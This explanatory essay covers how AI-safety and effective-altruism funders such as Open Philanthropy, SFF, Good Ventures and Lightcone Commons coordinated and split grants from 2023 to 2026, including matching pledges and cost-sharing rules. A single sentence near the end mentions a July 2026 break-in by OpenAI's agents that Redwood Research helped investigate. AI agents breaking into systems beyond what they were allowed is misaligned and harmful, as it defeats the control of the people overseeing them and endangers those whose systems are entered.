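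By mid-September the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million, according to an update by Linch (2023). With matching, that was enough to spend $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. Donors had used up the Long-Term Future Fund's whole match by 21 December. By then the EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match and did not expect to use all of it before the offer ended in January. Open Philanthropy had supplied most of the Infrastructure Fund's budget, and few other donors were willing to take over.

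The fund managers believed they were turning away good projects. Lawrence Chan, who assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them, but the fund was on course to afford far fewer. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen at the fund. These remarks come from a fundraising appeal, but Habryka pointed to a specific group of applicants, people who had just finished the SERI MATS training programme and needed money to continue their research.

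### The disputed $200,000

The matching arrangement set terms between Open Philanthropy and the public, but no similar agreement covered projects that both Open Philanthropy and SFF wanted to fund. In spring 2024, in a comment on Open Philanthropy's annual review on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linda Linsefors relayed a story about an AI safety project that both had promised money, Open Philanthropy first and then SFF. According to the story, Open Philanthropy cut its grant before paying by exactly the amount SFF had offered, which made SFF's grant meaningless.

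She soon corrected this, with an anonymous account from someone involved. The project had applied to Open Philanthropy and was still in discussions around the end of 2022 when it received a $200,000 speculation grant from SFF. These are fast grants that one authorised person can make ahead of a funding round. Open Philanthropy then agreed to pay for the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. Linsefors apologised and said nobody had broken a promise.

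The person involved still objected because Open Philanthropy had saved $200,000 to spend on other things it liked, while SFF saved nothing, and Open Philanthropy had not discussed the deduction with SFF. This is the giver's dilemma of 2014, except that SFF moved first by accident. Speculation grants are meant to be quick, so SFF will often commit before a slower funder has decided, and the slower funder can then deduct SFF's grant from its own. But the person also regretted not telling Open Philanthropy clearly that part of SFF's money was available for other work. If Open Philanthropy had known, it might not have deducted the full amount.

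An Open Philanthropy employee could not identify the case but agreed that, generally, it is "not good to fully funge" against another grantmaker's money after agreeing to fund something. In the corrected story, though, Open Philanthropy made the deduction before it agreed to anything, so it could have followed that principle and still left SFF's grant with almost no effect.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended some reductions, citing his own case. Open Philanthropy had approved a grant for him and then reduced it by the amount of a smaller grant he had from another source. He found this extremely reasonable, because the money covered his salary for a fixed period of research and he would not have worked longer for more.

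Nanda also suggested reasons why a funder might reduce a grant. A project may be good with $100,000 but worse with $200,000 if the extra money leads it to grow too fast. A funder may also want to pay only its fair share. It could wait to see who else is interested, which delays the project, or promise the full amount and halve it if another funder joins. Nanda thought the second approach was more efficient, but recognised that it gives applicants a reason to conceal other grants and other funders a reason to avoid anything Open Philanthropy might support.

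Habryka thought that funders should usually not change a grant they had promised. He also suggested a rule he had used as a recommender for SFF and Lightspeed Grants. When two funders give similar amounts each year but disagree about how much funding an organisation should have in total, each pays half of the total it favours, so the organisation receives the average of the two.

Suppose one funder would take a project to $100,000 and the other would take it to $150,000.

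| What happens | Lower funder pays | Higher funder pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower funder pays first, higher funder tops up | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Higher funder pays first | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Halfway rule | $50,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 |

Without a rule, the project gets $150,000 whichever funder goes first, but the order of the grants determines how much each pays. The lower funder can save $100,000 by waiting. Under the halfway rule, the order makes no difference, and neither funder's payment depends on the other's. If the lower funder decides the project deserves $20,000 more, it pays another $10,000, and the project receives the full $10,000. The halfway rule is the 2015 splitting rule applied to two funders who can talk to each other.

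Sometimes the funders talk too late. If the lower funder has already promised $100,000 when the other adds $50,000, Habryka thought that funder could fairly take back $25,000, reducing its share to $75,000 and the total to $125,000. The project gets the same total, but the funder that moved first still pays more.

The rule, like the S-process, depends on both funders admitting their interest. If the lower funder hid its interest, it would save $50,000 and the project would get the full $150,000 from the other funder. An equal split is also not obviously fair between Open Philanthropy and SFF, because their budgets are so different. If Open Philanthropy were the lower funder, it could instead pay two thirds of its level, the share it had sometimes used for AI groups, while SFF paid one third of its own. The project would then get about $67,000 from Open Philanthropy and $50,000 from SFF.

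### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

A few months later Good Ventures, the field's main source of money, announced that it was leaving a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that it did not plan to enter new ones soon. It said that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value" of the work in those areas. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff. It expected to leave significant opportunities unfunded and hoped that other donors would fund some of them.

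The announcement did not name the areas. Open Philanthropy gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one example of a field that its staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Rethink Priorities, which had relied on Good Ventures for much of its animal work, described the effects in reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding.

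The giver's dilemma did not cause these gaps, and a rule for sharing costs could not have restored Good Ventures' funding. An unfunded project can look the same from outside whether potential funders are waiting for one another, think it weak, or have ruled out that kind of work.

Berger described a clear case in global health of one funder holding back because another was already active. In 2021, Open Philanthropy commissioned a report on lead poisoning, which affects about half the children in poorer countries. GiveWell was already making grants in the area, and Open Philanthropy decided that GiveWell "had it covered". Open Philanthropy made only three lead grants in the next two and a half years, before starting its own programme. Berger considered the delay a mistake and blamed part of it on other hesitations. But Open Philanthropy might have stopped deferring to GiveWell much sooner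 if the two had discussed how much money the problem could absorb.

AI Safety Camp went without a grant because a funder judged it weak. The camp brings together teams to work on AI safety projects, each under a research lead. Habryka assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier camps. He still thought well of those grants, but he judged the new research leads to be markedly worse, and almost none of their projects excited him. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against any grant.

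No coordination rule would have helped the camp here, because the fund had decided to give it nothing. Another funder could still reasonably disagree with that decision. An independent evaluation had looked at what past camps achieved, but Habryka set that record aside because he thought the inputs had changed. One of the camp's organisers had earlier understood that Habryka was also not very interested in the camp's projects on preventing the building of uncontrollable AI. A donor who thinks such work matters has less reason to follow his verdict, and would find his explanation much more useful than the rejection alone.

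Open Philanthropy gave such explanations less often, so people guessed at its reasons. In 2024 Habryka listed organisations that he believed could no longer get its money, among them MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Long-Term Future Fund and his own Lightcone Infrastructure. He thought the main obstacle was concern for Moskovitz's reputation, and that Open Philanthropy would not support policy work even slightly to the right of centre. In Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview, he added that a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to take part in the podcast but sent a written response.

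Habryka's list mixes different kinds of case, and much of it is his best guess. He had a stake in it, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of Lightcone's work outside the forum LessWrong. He also named the Alignment Research Center, but noted that it had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. By his account, this choice still left less money for the groups that Open Philanthropy had refused, because the centre and METR, a group that tests AI models, took up a very large share of the money from other funders.

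Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, answered several of these claims later that year. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why it declined a grant were wrong, and that it often declined because another funder was a better fit. Some policy groups outside the United States do better with local funding, and other groups prefer a donor without Open Philanthropy's ties to particular AI companies or grantees. Open Philanthropy passed such projects to more than twenty other philanthropists. Over the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

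Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled out funding some right-of-centre AI policy work, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such groups, but he had found few good enough to recommend. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He also estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so a project Good Ventures rejected would usually stay unfunded. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team.

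Both men accepted that Good Ventures turned down some grants for reasons unrelated to their quality. This partly answers the critic who had asked Todd in 2021 why anyone should think a project is good if Open Philanthropy doesn't fund it. A donor who knows about a restriction can give the refusal less weight, but funding the project instead may still be difficult. Habryka said that an organisation linked to an excluded area could lose its funding for everything else it did, and in that case another donor could not simply pay for the excluded part.

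Moskovitz defended broad exclusions in comments on the announcement, which now appear as anonymous because he deleted his account. He wrote that he could not know everyone in the community and had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust by default. He objected to the phrase "PR risk" as too narrow, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were also at stake and were more limited than money. He wanted more funders to share those burdens, and he regretted that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Habryka from building ways to bring such funders in. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, the latter case by case.

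## Matching pledges and a shared platform for splitting grants (2025 and 2026)

In 2025 SFF began offering part of its money as matching pledges. Jaan Tallinn promises to match outside donations made to an organisation before a deadline, at a set rate and up to a cap. The organisation picks the deadline and the rate, which can range from 0.25x to 4x. A $100,000 pledge pays out in full once outside donors have given $50,000 at a 2x rate, or $400,000 at 0.25x.

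The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists matching pledges to 29 organisations, worth $8.8 million of the round's $34.3 million. Most of the organisations chose a one-for-one match, but four chose 0.25x, which gives them $0.25 for each dollar they raise from outside donors. To claim every pledge in full, the 29 would need to raise about $15.4 million from outside donors, including about $9.1 million for those four.

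Low matching rates make the money harder to claim, but they could also help applicants, because the S-process gave a boost for accepting a pledge based on the outside money needed to claim it. To claim each of Tallinn's dollars, an organisation must raise $4 from others at a rate of 0.25x, but only 25 cents at 4x. If the algorithm counted all of that outside money, a dollar from Tallinn would bring the organisation $5 at 0.25x and $1.25 at 4x.

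The organisation deserves that credit only if the pledge causes the donations. Otherwise, the boost rewards it for money it would have raised anyway. A former SFF applicant who had received a pledge later said that "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual".

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure was one of the four that chose 0.25x. SFF recommended $1,311,000 for it, including a $500,000 matching pledge that expired at the end of March 2026 and a $150,000 speculation grant that SFF had already awarded. That left $661,000. SFF also made some speculation grants conditional on matching. If Lightcone's was one of these, its matching pledge was effectively $650,000, and it needed $2.6 million from other donors to claim all of it.

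Suppose someone was thinking of giving Lightcone $1,000 under the $650,000 pledge.

| What would happen without the gift | Extra money from Tallinn | Lightcone gains |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors reach $2.6m anyway | $0 | $1,000 |
| They fall short, and Tallinn keeps what is unclaimed | $250 | $1,250 |
| They fall short, but Tallinn gives Lightcone the unclaimed money in a later round | $0 in the long run | $1,000 |

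SFF did not assign unclaimed money to another purpose in its announcement, so presumably it stays with Tallinn. If he would spend it on other projects, the match only redirects it, as Open Philanthropy's 2023 match did. If a donor again values the two uses at 10 and 8 per dollar, the match makes a gift only 5% more valuable, so it should hardly affect the donor's decision.

The pledges discourage donors from waiting for SFF to pay. With a one-for-one match, a donor who holds back $100,000 costs the project $200,000. But this works only if Tallinn is willing to let unmatched pledges lapse, even when his advisers think the project is good. An organisation that misses its target can also apply again the next year, and recommenders who see a larger gap may then fill it.

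### Faster grants between rounds

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months, and grantees receive their money after that. Most recipients of speculation grants get theirs within a month of approval, according to SFF's guidance for 2026. Speculators, who approve these grants, each have a budget. SFF settles their grants in the next round by paying money back into those budgets.

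SFF then deducts the early grant from the amount the round recommends. If the early grant was larger, the organisation keeps it and gets nothing more. For example, the Center for AI Safety had a speculation grant of about $434,000 in 2025, but the round recommended only $289,000. About $6.2 million of the money recommended that year had already gone out as speculation grants. Another $590,000 had gone out beyond what the recommenders thought the recipients should get, a fairly small cost for paying so much of the money early.

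A speculation grant is also how an application normally enters a round. Recommenders can add applications without one but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Mowshowitz reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that even after this filter, recommenders had over 200 applications to consider in 2026. SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer than expected and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

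According to Habryka, SFF stopped making speculation grants to advocacy groups in 2026. SFF gives no reason in its guidance for the round. Advocacy groups often need money quickly, because a legislature may vote on a bill before a funding round ends. If the change also removed their usual way into the round, they would need a recommender to add them individually.

### One large funder or two

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it organised its work into funds that several donors can join. Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants, so donors to the same fund don't have to negotiate over each project.

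Good Ventures could still offset a new donor's money by cutting its own contribution to a fund. A new donor therefore needs to know how Good Ventures sets that contribution, much as GiveWell's donors did in 2015.

In 2026 people in the field also debated whether two bodies like Coefficient Giving would do better than one twice the size. A single funder investigates each applicant only once and avoids the delays that arise when two funders each wait for the other to pay. But if it turns down a good project, the project may not find funding elsewhere. If two funders each miss a good project 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. However, a second funder also gives harmful projects another chance at funding, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

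A second large funder would also help organisations that rely too heavily on the first. If each paid half of a group's budget, neither could force the group to close by withdrawing. However, these advantages depend on the two funders having separate money as well as separate staff. If Good Ventures paid for both, both would probably have to follow its exclusions, and a fall in its wealth would leave both with less to give.

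### How Lightcone Commons splits a grant

Habryka's own answer, announced in July 2026, was a platform where funders share applications and costs but keep control of their money. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join, and the plan is to hold a round every three months. The platform builds on the S-process, with evaluators filling the role of SFF's recommenders.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains that every funder and evaluator enters a "funding order". A funder might pay for project Alpha until another dollar there is no better than a dollar to project Beta, then fund both until another dollar to either is no better than a dollar to Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can also put evaluators in their order to delegate some or all of their giving. Evaluators have to rank projects as if they were the only funder in the round.

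When two participants want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that both support. If one wants to give more, it pays the rest alone. In Habryka's example, one funder would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, so they would split the first $100,000 and the second funder would pay the remaining $50,000.

| Case | Less keen funder pays | Keener funder pays | Project receives |
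|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Less keen funder's budget is three times as large | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Less keen funder hides its interest | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

If the two funders have equal budgets, each pays half of the first $100,000, and the keener one adds $50,000. If the less keen funder has three times as much money as the other, it pays three quarters of the first $100,000, and the keener funder pays the remaining $25,000 plus the final $50,000.

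The halfway rule that Habryka described in 2024 would have given this project $125,000. On the new platform, the project gets the full amount the keener funder thinks it deserves, and the less keen funder's view affects only how they split the cost. Suppose the two have equal budgets and the less keen funder raises its figure to $120,000. Its share rises from $50,000 to $60,000, but the project still gets $150,000. This frees $10,000 of the keener funder's money for whatever it would support next.

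So funders on the platform still have a reason to hide a shared favourite. If the two budgets are equal, the less keen funder saves $50,000 by leaving the project out of its order. It saves more, $75,000, if its budget is three times the other funder's. Hiding the project might also make the keener funder run out of money sooner and leave the project with less than $150,000.

A funder can also pay less, without misstating its preferences, by bringing less of its money to the platform. Lightcone Commons bases each funder's share on what it gives in that round, so money it gives elsewhere doesn't count. Suppose two funders each have $10 million and both want to support a $3 million project. If both bring all their money to the platform, each pays $1.5 million. If one brings only $2 million and spends the other $8 million on its own favourites, it pays a sixth of the cost, or $500,000. A funder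 may have good reasons to try a new platform with a small part of its budget.

Mowshowitz thought that people could participate honestly and get good results, and that attempts to game the system would be too obvious to work. By default, other funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order, so they will probably notice if an evaluator leaves out a project they have praised for years. A new donor with no public record can hide an interest more easily. Mowshowitz also credited SFF with shutting out people who tried to game it, and said the new platform would have to do the same.

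### Revision, payment and fees

Near the end of a round, funders lock in their budgets and orders. If one of them makes a change, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. If the funders keep cycling through the same changes, Habryka will broker a compromise or remove a funder.

This prevents anyone from gaining by making a secret change at the last minute, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of Alice and Bob. If Alice withdraws from their shared favourite, Bob can see the change and withdraw too. But he may still prefer paying the whole cost to losing the project, in which case Alice gets what she wanted. Seeing the change does let him object, and remember her behaviour in the next round.

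After lock-in, funders have two months to pay. Habryka will permanently ban any funder that doesn't pay in time, and will try to find a replacement funder for the affected projects. The threat of a ban should matter more to a foundation that expects to return every quarter than to someone who plans to give once. Before lock-in, funders can leave or reduce their budgets without penalty, so applicants can't rely on the amounts funders announce at the start.

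Habryka also kept a version of speculation grants. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person makes an early grant to a project, the first money the next round assigns to the project goes towards repaying the budget. For example, if the early grant was $10,000 and the round awards $30,000, $10,000 goes back to the budget and the project receives the other $20,000. The funders in the round therefore share the cost of the early grant. In the dispute over the $200,000 speculation grant, Open Philanthropy had kept the whole saving. The method works only if the later funders take part in the same round.

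He dropped some of SFF's other rules. Projects no longer need an early grant to get full consideration, and evaluators can skip subjects they don't know well. Matching pledges get no automatic boost, so evaluators have to judge whether a match would bring in more money. One commenter said it would be strange for Moskovitz's money on the platform to match his money at Coefficient Giving.

Funders usually pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators who direct the money and 3% to the platform. Larger funders get a discount. Funders pay the platform's share even if they send the money themselves. In return, they get access to applications that Lightcone has imported from other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. This should make it less likely that two funders will consider the same project without knowing about each other.

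### Who joined the first round

In July, Habryka expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders came to about $24 million.

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3m and $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m |
| ARM Fund, which works on AI risk | about $2m |
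| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

Tallinn's match had a threshold, which made the other funders' pledges more valuable. The other funders had together offered about $14.3 million, enough to bring in his money. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, their total would have fallen to $9.3 million, and the round could have lost Tallinn's match as well, for a total loss of $15 million. This gave Moskovitz a good reason to stay.

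Moskovitz, who in 2024 had wanted more funders to share the burden, planned to put $10 million into Habryka's platform over its first year if the first round went well. The sum is small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget, but it gives him a way to support projects without Coefficient Giving's staff choosing them.

The platform brought in more sources of money, but many of the evaluators already had ties to existing funders. Mowshowitz had served in four SFF rounds, Caleb Parikh represented both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, and two other evaluators came from MIRI, a longstanding SFF grantee. Habryka ran the platform, evaluated projects and chose most of the other evaluators, while his own organisation relied on donations. Funders can rely less on these evaluators by bringing their own or by choosing projects directly, but Habryka suggested that a funder set aside about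 50 hours to choose projects directly.

According to Lightcone Commons, the first round's funders had settled their grants by November 2026. The platform was also taking applications for an Epistemics Fund sponsored by Ought. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* states that those applications also enter the standard round. A specialised fund can therefore attract its own applicants without keeping them from other funders.

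### Money from the AI companies

Mowshowitz expected many new donors to come from Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies went public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, predicted that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His forecast covered giving to all causes and assumed that both companies would go public. If 1% of that money went to AI safety, it would be about $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025.

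Chen (2026) noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Its staff may be generous, but Mowshowitz thought most new donors would be busy people whose expertise lay elsewhere. He expected that by default they would choose safe, well-known organisations, be exploited by people after their money, or put off giving for years. He also expected them to coordinate badly with other funders.

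Having more funders would make it harder to detect when one hides its interest in a project. If two equal funders share a $1 million project and one hides its interest, the other pays an extra $500,000. If there are ten equal funders and one hides its interest, it saves $100,000, and each of the other nine pays only about $11,000 more. They may not notice, or may not think it worth an argument. Each funder gains less by hiding its interest in the larger group, but several may do it at once.

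The new money would also make AI safety work more dependent on the success of the companies it is meant to check. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies was coming to depend on what those companies were worth. Having many donors does little to reduce that dependence if they all hold the same kind of shares.

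Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI, and asked what would happen if the leading companies lost about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had got a 10% probability for such a fall from Anthropic's model, Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another comment was that the loss might matter less than it seemed, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but organisations that had hired staff because they expected grants would still have to pay those staff, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees found in 2022.
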